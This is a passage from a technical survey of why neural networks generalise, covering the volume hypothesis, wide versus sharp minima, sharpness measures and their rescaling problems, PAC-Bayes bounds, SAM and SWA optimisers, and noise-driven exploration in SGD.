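By "good", Wu and colleagues meant far better than guessing, and they set aside the differences among good solutions, though not all of these were small. ResNet-18 networks that classified every training image correctly had test accuracies between 79.1% and 84.6% on CIFAR-10, depending on how the researchers drew the starting weights. For three networks trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, SGD beat full-batch gradient descent by between 0.02 and 1.5 percentage points. Wu and colleagues judged this advantage too small to explain why networks generalise at all. Their estimate of volume, which uses the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, separated good solutions from bad ones but could hardly rank solutions that performed about equally well.

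A more direct test is to find solutions without gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks with several gradient-free optimisers. One of them, Guess and Check, draws all the weights at random and keeps the network only if it classifies every training example correctly. The kept networks are a random sample of the weights that fit the data, so their average test accuracy estimates how well a typical solution generalises. On small training sets, Chiang and colleagues found test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

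This method is practical only with small training sets. Randomly labelling 32 examples from two classes gets them all right about once in 4.3 billion tries, and each additional example doubles the average number of tries needed.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the match between SGD and Guess and Check to the SGD initialisation used by Chiang and colleagues, who drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. This gives large outputs. Once the network classifies every example correctly, its loss is almost zero and its gradients are tiny, so SGD practically stops while the decision boundary is still close to the training points. Guess and Check isn't affected, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive constant leaves the classification unchanged.

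Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small networks to tell the digit 0 from the digit 7 using 16 images. With the original scale for the starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. With a smaller, standard scale, SGD averaged 96.3%, while the Guess and Check average did not change. When SGD started from networks that Guess and Check had found, it improved nearly all of them. Good solutions were therefore a small fraction of those that fit the training data perfectly, at least with 16 examples.

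Some or all of SGD's advantage in that result could come from descending further in whatever basin it started in, so the result does not show that SGD had to search for a better one. Networks with zero training error can still differ in training loss, and SGD kept lowering the loss and moving the decision boundary away from the data after reaching zero error.

Guess and Check cannot test larger training sets, and Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, replaced it with a method from statistical physics, the Wang–Landau algorithm. They used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so that volume is a count of networks. The algorithm estimates g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, as follows:

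1. Flip a few weights at random and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimate of g.
3. Raise the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies, which discourages later visits to it.
4. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, make the increments in step 3 smaller, and continue until they are negligible.

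The walk is biased towards rare combinations of accuracies, so it reaches networks that random guessing would practically never find. Among networks with perfect training accuracy, a typical solution has the test accuracy Q at which g is largest. One estimate took up to 645 hours on a workstation with several graphics processors.

With 30 training images of handwritten digits, the typical solution of the smallest network scored 28.5% on test images, compared with 55.9% for SGD. With 600 images, the scores were 75.0% and 81.7%. The gap narrowed between 30 and 600 images for all three architectures on both datasets, but not always steadily. For the deeper network on digits, the gap to full-batch gradient descent fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 at 300 images, then rose to 12.6 at 600. Test accuracy also varied less among the fitting networks with more data, so there is less to gain from choosing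 among them.

In Pakman and colleagues' results, full-batch gradient descent also had a higher average than mini-batch training in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset, architecture and training-set size. Many of the differences were within the scatter between runs, but batch noise clearly did not give gradient training its lead over random sampling here.

For larger training sets, *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated volumes by simulating the weights as particles in a physical system. At low training loss, the networks that occupied the most volume generally did better than those SGD found. The version published in 2026 reports that this advantage was larger in narrow networks. Pakman and colleagues note that in one example it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

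Theory also leaves the role of width unsettled. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved that for matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for a neural network, Guess and Check generalises worse as width grows and better as depth grows. Peleg and Hein had found that width barely affected Guess and Check and that depth harmed it. In Pakman's binary networks, width mostly helped and depth had mixed effects.

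Part of the disagreement is over how to define the volume hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues define it as the claim that solutions with low test error fill most of the space of weights with zero training error. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes it as the idea that relative volume is the main influence, apart from the loss, on which networks gradient descent produces. The second version could be true and the first false if gradient descent favours large regions that do not have the lowest test error.

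In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) add correctly labelled data to a training set A, rather than wrongly labelled data. The resulting network also fits A, and it should generalise better than one trained on A alone. Peleg and Hein did the same with their narrowest network, training it on 400 examples, and found weights that generalised well but that SGD did not reach from the small training sets. Better solutions than the usual ones therefore exist, but training with little data does not find them.

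### The claim that wide minima are outnumbered

Iyer, Thejas and colleagues (2021) make the case for a long search in *Wide-minima Density Hypothesis and the Explore-Exploit Learning Rate Schedule*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs by SGD with momentum. Each run began at a learning rate of 0.1 and split the remaining epochs equally between 0.01 and 0.001. They call the epochs at 0.1 "explore" epochs, but they did not test whether the weights changed basin.

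| Epochs at rate 0.1 | Mean test accuracy, 4 runs (standard deviation) | Final training loss | Mean sharpness score, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.34% (0.13) | 0.0017 | 10.56 |
| 30 | 94.81% (0.15) | 0.0017 | 5.43 |
| 40 | 94.91% (0.14) | 0.0018 | not given |
| 60 | 95.01% (0.14) | 0.0018 | 3.86 |
| 80 | 95.05% (0.15) | 0.0019 | not given |
| 100 | 95.10% (0.14) | 0.0021 | 3.54 |

The sharpness score measures how much the loss can rise within a tiny neighbourhood of the solution. At a constant rate of 0.1, the training loss stops falling after about 50 epochs, but test accuracy continued to rise. The runs ended with similar training losses, slightly higher for those that did better on test data, so this is a fair example of premise 1.

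Test accuracy rises by 0.76 percentage points as the number of high-rate epochs goes from 0 to 100. This is 76 more of the 10,000 test images classified correctly, or about 13% fewer errors. More than half of the gain comes from the first 30 epochs. The last 40 add 0.09 points, about the size of the uncertainty in the difference between two means of four runs.

Iyer and colleagues also repeated the 30-epoch recipe 50 times from different starting weights. Test accuracy averaged 94.81%, but one run reached 95.24%, above the average for 100 high-rate epochs. Training longer at a low rate did not make up for the missing high-rate phase. After 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.001, the training loss had converged, but test accuracy was only 93.9%.

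Iyer and colleagues infer that narrow minima greatly outnumber wide ones. At a high learning rate, the weights leave narrow minima easily but tend to stay in a wide one once they reach it. If the two kinds were equally common, the weights would soon find a wide one, but the benefit of a high rate takes many epochs to appear. On this account, a run with a short high-rate phase finds a wide minimum only by luck.

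The lucky run is weak evidence. If the 50 results follow a normal distribution with the measured standard deviation of 0.15, the best of them should be about 95.15% by chance, which is above the 95.10% average. Reaching 95.24% would take only a little more luck.

A simple version of the hypothesis also fails to predict how much the runs vary. Suppose there were only two kinds of minimum, one giving 94.34% and the other 95.10%, and every epoch at 0.1 gave a 3.2% chance of reaching the better kind and staying there. The predicted averages would fit well, at 94.81% after 30 epochs, 94.99% after 60 and 95.07% after 100. But about 62% of the 30-epoch runs would then be as good as the long ones, compared with the observed one in 50, and their standard deviation would be about 0.4, compared with the observed 0.15. The data fit better with a gradual improvement that nearly all runs share, which could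 be a long series of moves to slightly wider minima or a slow drift along one valley.

Iyer and colleagues based the Knee schedule on this hypothesis. It holds the learning rate at a high value for a set time, then lowers it linearly to zero. The table gives accuracy for the two image datasets, BLEU (overlap with reference translations) for the two translation tasks, and F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, for question answering with BERT. Cosine decay lowers the rate along a cosine curve.

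| Task | Original schedule | Cosine decay | Linear decay | Knee | Knee, high rate for half the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.87 | 76.41 | 76.54 | 76.71 | 76.58 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.10 | 95.23 | 95.18 | 95.26 | 95.26 |
| German to English (IWSLT'14) | 34.97 | 35.21 | 34.97 | 35.53 | 35.23 |
| English to German (WMT'14) | 27.29 | 27.35 | 27.29 | 27.53 | 27.41 |
| Question answering, BERT-large | 91.34 | not run | 91.34 | 91.51 | 91.51 |

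Knee beat every alternative in the table, including the original ImageNet schedule by 0.84 points. When it spent a fixed half of the run at the high learning rate, it beat the better of cosine and linear decay by only 0.02 to 0.06 on the first four tasks. Most of the larger margins came from choosing the length of the high-rate phase separately for each task. Knee was more useful when training time was short. It matched the original ImageNet result in 50 epochs instead of 90, and the English-to-German result in 30 instead of 70.

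The translation gains partly reflect a better fit to the training data, not only better generalisation. On the German-to-English task, lengthening the high-rate phase from 5 epochs to 40 raised the BLEU score from 34.93 to 35.53, but it also lowered the model's perplexity on the training data, which rises and falls with the loss, from 3.29 to 3.00. On ImageNet, by contrast, Knee had a higher training loss than the original schedule (0.79 against 0.74) but better test accuracy.

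### Number and volume

Both claims can be true because density is about the number of minima, while volume also depends on their size. Suppose narrow minima outnumber wide ones by 10^5,000 to one, and each wide basin has 10^10,000 times the volume of a narrow one. Wide basins then make up all but about one part in 10^5,000 of their combined volume, even though almost every minimum is narrow.

This arrangement would also make a search unnecessary, because nearly every random start would already lie in a wide basin. That does not fit the runs in which Iyer and colleagues skipped the high learning rate, which ended about three times as sharp as the runs with 100 high-rate epochs. The volume measured around a finished solution may be a poor guide to where descent from typical starting weights leads. As Wu and colleagues define volume, most of it for a low-rate run seems to belong to solutions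 with about 94.3% accuracy, which are good by their standard but slightly worse than the best that ordinary training can reach.

The wide and narrow minima may also share a single basin, as Iyer and colleagues acknowledge, and a high learning rate might still be needed to get from one to the other. The split-training experiments of Frankle and colleagues also suggest a shared basin. The final basin of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 stopped depending on batch noise about 3% of the way through training, long before epoch 30 of a 200-epoch run. However, that was a different network and training recipe, and split training misses any move that both copies make together. Applying the branching test at epochs 30, 60 and 100 of a run like Iyer's would show whether the extra epochs change the basin.

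The two claims also concern gaps of very different sizes. Poisoning lowered the SVHN classifier's accuracy by 69 points. Ordinary image training produces no gap near that size, so no search is needed to avoid such solutions. On CIFAR-10, the possible gain from a longer phase at a high learning rate is less than one point.

Iyer's runs allow a rough comparison of how well different training schedules use compute. A single run of 10,000 epochs at the low rate scored 93.9%. Fifty runs of 200 epochs, each with 30 epochs at the high rate, use the same total compute, and the best of them scored 95.24%, though picking it requires held-out data. A single 200-epoch run with 100 epochs at the high rate scored 95.10% on average, using a fiftieth of the compute.

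## Flatness as a sign of a good solution

In Iyer and colleagues' runs, a longer phase at the high learning rate led to solutions that were flatter and slightly more accurate on test data. But training could lead to flat minima without their flatness helping the network, so the usual claim that flat minima generalise better needs separate evidence.

### Why a flat solution might generalise

The oldest argument is that flat minima should generalise better because they take less information to describe. Geoffrey Hinton, Sepp Hochreiter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and others made it in the 1990s, as *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) recounts. Rounding a weight in a flat minimum hardly changes the loss, so the weight takes fewer digits to write down. In the one-weight landscape described earlier, with valleys of curvature 20 and 1, the weight can move √20, or about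 4.5, times as far in the broad valley before the loss rises by a given amount, which saves log₂ 4.5, or about 2.2, bits.

A short description is evidence of generalisation because few networks have one. Suppose a researcher fixes the code that turns bits into weights before seeing the data. Then k bits can describe at most 2ᵏ networks. A network with a true error rate above e classifies n random examples correctly with probability below (1 − e)ⁿ, so the chance that any k-bit network with such an error rate fits the whole training set is at most 2ᵏ(1 − e)ⁿ. For 1,000 bits and 50,000 examples, that chance is far below 1% at e = 1.4%, so a 1,000-bit network that fits every example almost certainly has an error rate under 1.4%. For a million bits, the calculation gives no useful limit. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026),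 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber held that flatness alone does not ensure a short description, and that a minimum should be equally flat in every weight.

Another argument is that training loss and test loss average over different examples, so their landscapes differ slightly. If the test valley has the same shape as the training valley but lies 0.1 to one side, a network at the bottom of the training valley has an excess test loss of ½ × 20 × 0.1² = 0.1 in the narrow valley and 0.005 in the broad one. This assumes that the shift is the same size in both valleys, which is not guaranteed.

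PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") turn the description-length idea into a theorem about noisy weights. The researcher chooses a reference distribution P over weights before seeing the data and, after training, a distribution Q centred on the trained weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

test error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √{[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / 2n}

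The error of Q is the average error rate of networks drawn from it, and KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. A network does nearly as well on new data as on the training data if it tolerates noise in its weights and training did not move it far from a guess made in advance. If P and Q are both Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every weight, P is centred on zero and Q is centred on the trained weights w, then KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²). A flat solution tolerates a large σ, which makes this KL term small.

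For a network with a million weights of typical size 0.1, ‖w‖² is 10,000. With 50,000 training images, the penalty is about 0.22 if the solution tolerates noise of size 1. If it tolerates only noise of size 0.1, the penalty is about 2.2, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Most networks would not tolerate noise ten times the size of their weights, so a bound this simple gives no information about them. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that sharpness is a key term in some of the tighter bounds theorists have found. A small bound guarantees good performance, but a network with a large bound may perform well or badly.

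### Equivalent networks with different sharpness

A network with two weights, u and v, is enough to show a serious problem with all this. Let its output be f(x) = v·ReLU(ux), and train it with squared error on the single example x = 1, y = 1. For positive u the loss is ½(uv − 1)², which is zero wherever uv = 1. At such a minimum the Hessian is

H = [v², uv; uv, u²]

and its eigenvalues are 0 and u² + v². Now multiply u by 10 and divide v by 10. The output is the same for every input, but the sharpness rises fiftyfold.

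| | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for positive x | x | x |
| Sharpness (largest eigenvalue) | 2 | 100.01 |
| Learning rate below which gradient descent is stable | 1 | 0.02 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to v | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Worst loss if each weight may change by 10% | 0.022 | 0.022 |

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, studied networks with one hidden ReLU layer. They proved that for any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, there are equivalent sets of weights at which the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. The equivalent networks all have the same test error, so the largest eigenvalue alone cannot determine it.

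Measuring flatness by volume does not avoid the problem. Dinh and colleagues considered the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays within ε of its lowest value. They proved that this region has infinite volume for every minimum of such a network, so all minima are equally flat by this measure. In the two-weight case, the region is a strip around the curve uv = 1 that narrows as u grows but still has infinite area.

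Rescaling affects the description-length argument less than it affects the largest eigenvalue. In the rescaled network, u can be rounded ten times as coarsely but v must be rounded ten times as finely, so the total number of bits is unchanged. Dinh and colleagues similarly point out that the KL divergence used in arguments for flat minima does not depend on how the parameters are written, whereas flatness does. A PAC-Bayes bound also depends on both sharpness and the size of the weights, and *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* observes that simple rescalings which lower one often raise the other.

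### Measures that rescaling cannot change

The last row of the table suggests a repair: let each weight vary in proportion to its own size. Adaptive sharpness does this. In its worst-case form it is

S(w) = max over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| of L(w + δ) − L(w)

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, showed that adaptive sharpness is unaffected by the main weight rescalings possible in ResNets and vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches). Once a classifier gets every training example right, however, scaling up its outputs lowers both the loss and the adaptive sharpness, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also computed a version that first divides the outputs by their spread across classes.

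Other candidates include Relative Flatness, which weights blocks of the Hessian by products of the weights, and the Fisher–Rao norm, which uses the gradients multiplied by the weights. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) divides the eigenvalues of a layer's Hessian by their total and measures how unevenly they are spread. Huang and Deng favour local entropy, which measures how much low-loss volume surrounds a solution. However, its usual version defines nearness by ordinary distance between weights, so rescaling changes it too.

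Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error in several large collections of networks. They measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when sharpness and test error put the networks in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order reverses the other.

| Networks | What varied | Relation between sharpness and test error |
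|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | Near zero or negative, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2% |
| 72 models from CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, length of training, augmentation and others | No useful relation on ImageNet; negative on altered kinds of image |
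| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | At most 0.04, even on tests where accuracy varied widely |
| ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation and others | Strong among networks with the same augmentation; 0.30 or −0.36 overall, depending on the version |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | As for ResNet-18 | −0.68 without output scaling |

Both CIFAR-10 collections include only networks with at most 1% training error, so insufficient training does not explain the failures. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested the weaker claim that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too, and found no support for it in any of these settings.

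*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* suggests that sharpness mostly tracks the learning rate. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, a higher learning rate gave lower adaptive sharpness. A high rate tends to help a ResNet trained from scratch, so flatness looks like a good sign in that setting. When CLIP is fine-tuned, a high rate damages features that the model learned from a much larger dataset, and the flatter models do worse on unfamiliar images.

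Diagonal linear networks show why no single measure of sharpness may work everywhere. In these networks, each input xᵢ has an effective weight βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, like a separate copy of the two-weight network. With suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ| and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. The solution β = (3, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter than β = (1, 1, 1, 1) on average (3 against 4) but sharper in the worst case (3 against 1). A small sum is the better sign of a good solution if only a few inputs matter, while a small maximum is better if all inputs matter about equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a problem where few inputs matter. The suitable measure had a rank correlation with test loss of about 0.8, but choosing it required knowing the structure of the answer in advance.

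In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained small networks to separate an inner ring of points from an outer one and moved the rings closer together in steps, with 100 runs at each step. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but the minima became sharper as the gap narrowed, as measured by both the Fisher–Rao norm and Relative Flatness. Networks that memorised scrambled labels were also sharper, by far more under Relative Flatness, but the first result shows that a sharp network has not necessarily memorised anything.

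Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ten sets of networks on image datasets, using the same starting weights and data order within each set. Networks trained with weight decay, augmentation or an optimiser meant to find flat minima often ended up sharper than networks trained without these methods, yet performed better on test data. Among the networks trained without them, flatness was associated with a small gap between training and test performance. Differences in training loss may explain part of this reversal, because a classifier with very low training loss looks flat by most measures, and regularisation tends to prevent the loss from falling that far.

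Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a language model. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, they trained the 124-million-weight GPT-2 from scratch on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, with various learning rates and batch sizes. Under AdamW, the largest eigenvalue had a strong negative correlation with the gap between training and test loss, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps.

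Tuci and colleagues propose a measure, the "sharpness dimension", that uses the whole spectrum of the Hessian. One gradient step with learning rate η multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector with curvature a by |1 − ηa|. The logarithm of this factor is positive if the displacement grows and negative if it shrinks. The sharpness dimension is the number of logarithms that can be added, in descending order, before the sum falls below zero, plus a fraction: the last non-negative sum divided by the size of the next logarithm. For logarithms of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4, the first two sum to 0.2, so the sharpness dimension is 2 + 0.2/0.4 = 2.5. Variants of the measure had the most consistent positive correlations with the generalisation gap across SGD, SGD with momentum and AdamW. The measure includes the learning rate explicitly, so some of its success may have the same source as that of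 ordinary sharpness on ResNets. GPT-2 is also tiny compared with current language models.

### When flat solutions provably generalise

Whether flatness guarantees generalisation depends partly on the loss function. Earlier work had proved that flat solutions of two-layer ReLU networks whose input is a single number cannot overfit under squared loss. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, proved that arbitrarily flat solutions of these networks can overfit under logistic loss, which is common in classification. The curvature of this loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so at an output of 10 it is only about 0.00005. A network that is certain everywhere, even where it is wrong, is therefore in an almost flat region of the loss landscape. Flatness still gives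 near-optimal generalisation guarantees between the outermost inputs at which the network is uncertain.

Whether flat solutions generalise also depends on the data. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs convex problems, whose losses have no separate basins, in which flat solutions fail on new data and sharp ones generalise perfectly. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, point out that a counterexample of this type relies on inputs made of zeros and ones, with some coordinate equal to 0 in every training example. The training loss then does not change with the weight for that coordinate, even though the weight can affect predictions on new examples.

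*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) identifies three possible outcomes for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, depending on the architecture and data. In some cases, flatness provably implies generalisation. In others, some of the flattest networks fail on new data, and so do the algorithms that minimise sharpness. In the remaining cases, some of the flattest networks fail but those algorithms still generalise, so flatness cannot be the whole reason for their success.

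Vardhan and colleagues prove a positive result for more natural data, with Gaussian inputs and labels that depend on only a few directions in the input. The network has one hidden layer and fits the training set exactly. Rescaling can make a bad solution flatter, but only up to a limit. In the two-weight example, u² + v² cannot fall below 2 while uv = 1. For ReLU networks trained on n examples, a natural class of bad solutions stays roughly √n times as sharp as the flattest possible fit (about 22 times for 500 examples), however they are rescaled.

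They also prove that every solution within a constant factor of the flattest possible one generalises if the network can closely represent the true rule and the labels contain almost no noise. For the 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units in their experiments, the noise must be about 0.0006 or less, up to a constant, for labels of typical size 1. The theorem does not cover comparisons between two solutions that are both far from the flattest, which are the usual case when experimenters compare optimizers.

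### Seeking flatness without exploring

An optimizer can look for flat places without moving between basins. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced, replaces the loss at the current weights with the worst loss nearby:

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

Finding the worst point exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates it with one uphill step and then descends using the gradient it finds there:

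1. ε̂ = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖
2. wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ + ε̂)

Each SAM update needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the computation. In the one-weight landscape with ρ = 0.1, the SAM objective adds 0.1 to the loss at the floor of the narrow valley and 0.005 at the floor of the broad one. The broad valley therefore has the lower SAM objective even if the narrow valley's floor is lower in the original loss by less than 0.095. But the hill between the valleys remains and the narrow valley still has its own minimum, so a run that starts there and takes small steps stays there.

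SAM also inherits the rescaling problem because it measures ε by ordinary distance. In the two-weight network, the worst loss within 0.1 of the weights is about 0.011 at (1, 1) and about 0.5 at (10, 0.1), so SAM prefers (1, 1) even though both settings compute the same function. *Monge SAM* (Jacobsen and Arvanitidis, 2025) points out the rescaling problem and proposes a version of SAM that avoids it. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) penalises sharpness more directly, using a formula for an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue. The method reached solutions as flat as SAM's, but the formula applies only to networks with one hidden layer and cross-entropy loss.

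Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) leaves the training run alone and averages the weights it visits late in training:

w_SWA ← (l·w_SWA + w)/(l + 1)

where l is the number of weight settings averaged so far. If the weights are bouncing between the walls of a valley, at 0.5 and −0.4 for example, the average lies close to the floor. It usually needs no extra gradient computations.

Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, compared the two methods on 42 tasks. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, they trained the same convolutional network from the same starting weights. The largest eigenvalue was 673 for the ordinary solution, 265 with SWA, 237 with SAM and 117 when they averaged the weights along a SAM run. The SWA solution lay in the same basin as the ordinary one, but a high barrier separated the SAM solution from it. That barrier is weak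 evidence of exploration, because Kwok and colleagues produced one by altering a single weight at the start of training, while SAM alters every update from the start.

The table gives changes in test score, in percentage points, for some of these tasks. The scores are accuracies except for the code task (F1), link prediction (mean reciprocal rank) and protein functions (area under the ROC curve).

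| Task and model | Ordinary training | SWA | SAM | Averaged SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 80.93 | +1.62 | +1.82 | +2.24 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 92.77 | −0.12 | +0.19 | +0.13 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI), RoBERTa | 87.41 | +0.08 | +0.39 | +0.35 |
| Code summarisation, graph network (GCN) | 16.04 | +0.73 | +0.36 | +0.93 |
| Link prediction (Citation2), GCN | 79.52 | −0.05 | +1.32 | +1.50 |
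| Link prediction (Citation2), GraphSAGE | 81.95 | +1.15 | −0.31 | +0.86 |
| Protein functions, GraphSAGE | 77.79 | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.11 |

The largest gain was 2.60 points, for another convolutional network on CIFAR-100. Kaddour and colleagues report a largest drop of 0.30 points, although their results include a drop of 0.46 for averaged SAM on one small language task. SAM was the best method on seven of ten language tasks, while SWA improved results on only one. On the twelve graph tasks, SWA beat ordinary training on ten and SAM did so on four. Changing only the layer could also reverse which of the two did better, as the two link-prediction rows show.

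Flatness did not reliably predict these gains. In the code task, one network's largest eigenvalue was 16.65 after ordinary training, 16.79 with SWA and 11.31 with SAM, but SWA raised the test score more than SAM did for both networks trained on that task. On the protein task, where neither method helped, the lowest training loss and the lowest test loss lay at quite different points on the line between solutions, so the test valley was not a slightly shifted copy of the training valley.

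The language models in this comparison were RoBERTa-base and a question-answering model built on T5, both small and already pretrained. The results therefore concern fine-tuning and do not show whether either method helps in pretraining a language model with billions of weights.

### What a sharpness figure can stand in for

Sharpness has uses that do not depend on a theory of generalisation. It limits the learning rate at which gradient descent is stable, and when it is low, small changes to the weights, such as rounding them to fewer digits, hardly raise the training loss.

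Sharpness is most reliable as a proxy for test error among networks with the same architecture, data, loss function and augmentation, and about the same training loss. The runs of Iyer and colleagues nearly meet these conditions, but the length of the high-learning-rate phase could have affected sharpness and accuracy independently. A stronger test would be to keep the learning-rate schedule fixed, lower sharpness by other means, and check whether accuracy improves.

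SWA can cut the largest Hessian eigenvalue by more than half without leaving the basin, so low sharpness is not evidence that a run explored, either. In single-pass training, there is no gap between training and test loss for flatness to predict.

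## Exploration driven by gradient noise

Whether or not flatness indicates good generalisation, the argument for exploration needs a mechanism that moves the weights between basins and favours the better ones, and gradient noise is the usual candidate. The simplest model treats the weights as a particle in a warm fluid, where random collisions push it equally in every direction. Gradient noise behaves differently, but this model shows what noise can do and how long it takes.

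### Two valleys with equal noise

Suppose the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point, so that the covariance of the single-example gradients is C = c·I, where I is the identity matrix. Over a long run of small steps, the weights then visit each point with probability density

p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T), where T = ηc/(2B)

Physicists call this the Gibbs distribution and T the temperature. Huang and Deng use this distribution as the reference case for SGD, whose temperature is proportional to η/B.

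Take two valleys in one dimension with floors at the same height. One has curvature 2, the other has curvature 20, and the barrier between them is much higher than T. The time spent in a valley of curvature a is proportional to

∫ exp(−aw²/2T) dw = √(2πT/a)

The flat valley therefore gets √(20/2), or about 3.2, times as much time as the sharp one, so it accounts for 76% of the total. The temperature cancels out, so more noise does not change this ratio as long as T stays well below the barrier height.

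The odds in favour of the flat valley multiply with each added dimension. If the sharp valley is ten times as curved in each of d directions, the odds are 10^(d/2) to 1, so the weights spend 91% of the time in the flat valley in two dimensions and 99.999% in ten. As in the volume argument, noise spreads the weights over the available volume, and the flat valley has more of it.

If the floor of the sharp valley is also lower by δ, the one-dimensional odds of being in the flat valley fall to √10·exp(−δ/T), and the two valleys are equally likely when δ is about 1.15T. In this case a higher temperature favours the flat valley, because it reduces the effect of the difference in depth.

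### How long a crossing takes

These odds describe a run long enough to cross the barrier many times. For a barrier of height ΔL, the average time to leave a valley is approximately

τ ≈ (2π/√(ab)) · exp(ΔL/T)

where a is the curvature at the floor, b is the size of the curvature at the top of the barrier, and τ is the number of steps multiplied by η. This is Kramers' formula, from the theory of chemical reactions. The exponential comes from the Gibbs distribution. While the weights are in the valley, the density at the top of the barrier is exp(−ΔL/T) times the density at the floor, so they are in a position to cross only that small a fraction of the time. To get there, they need a streak of kicks that happen to point uphill while the gradient pulls them back at every step.

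With η = 0.01 and a = b = 20, the part of the formula before the exponential comes to about 31 steps. A barrier of 5T multiplies this by 148, giving about 4,700 steps, and a barrier of 10T multiplies it by 22,000, giving about 690,000. A run of 100,000 steps would cross the lower barrier about twenty times and would have roughly one chance in seven of crossing the higher one. Halving the batch size doubles T, so the higher barrier would then take about 4,700 steps to cross.

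The formula also reproduces the 76%. The barrier is the same height from both sides, so the escape rates differ only in the factor √a, and the weights leave the sharp valley √10 times as fast as the flat one.

### Noise that follows the loss and the curvature

SGD noise departs from this picture in two ways, which are easiest to see with squared loss. The gradient for one example is

∇ℓᵢ = (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; w)

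The factor in brackets is the network's error on that example. When the network fits every example exactly, all the single-example gradients are zero and so is the noise. Its size therefore follows the loss. The other factor, ∇f, is large in directions where a change in the weights changes the outputs a lot, and those are also the directions in which the loss is steep. If the errors and the output gradients are roughly independent across examples, then near a good fit

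C(w) ≈ 2L(w)·H(w)

where H is the Hessian. In a bowl with curvatures 20 and 1, the noise variance is 20 times as large along the steep direction, and it halves everywhere when the loss halves.

Wu, Zhang and Su (2022), in *When does SGD favor flat minima?*, call this approximation very crude and replace it with a weaker condition that they can check. They define an alignment factor

μ(w) = Tr(C·H) / (2L·‖H‖²_F)

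in which Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix and ‖H‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The factor is 1 when the approximation is exact. They proved that it stays above a positive constant for linear networks with unlimited data and for a simple model with random features. They also found it clearly positive throughout training in small nonlinear networks, and nearly independent of the number of weights. For VGG and ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10, it was only about 0.01, rising to about 0.1 when they cut the task down to two classes. The noise in realistic networks thus leans towards steep directions, but it is much weaker there than the simple formula predicts.

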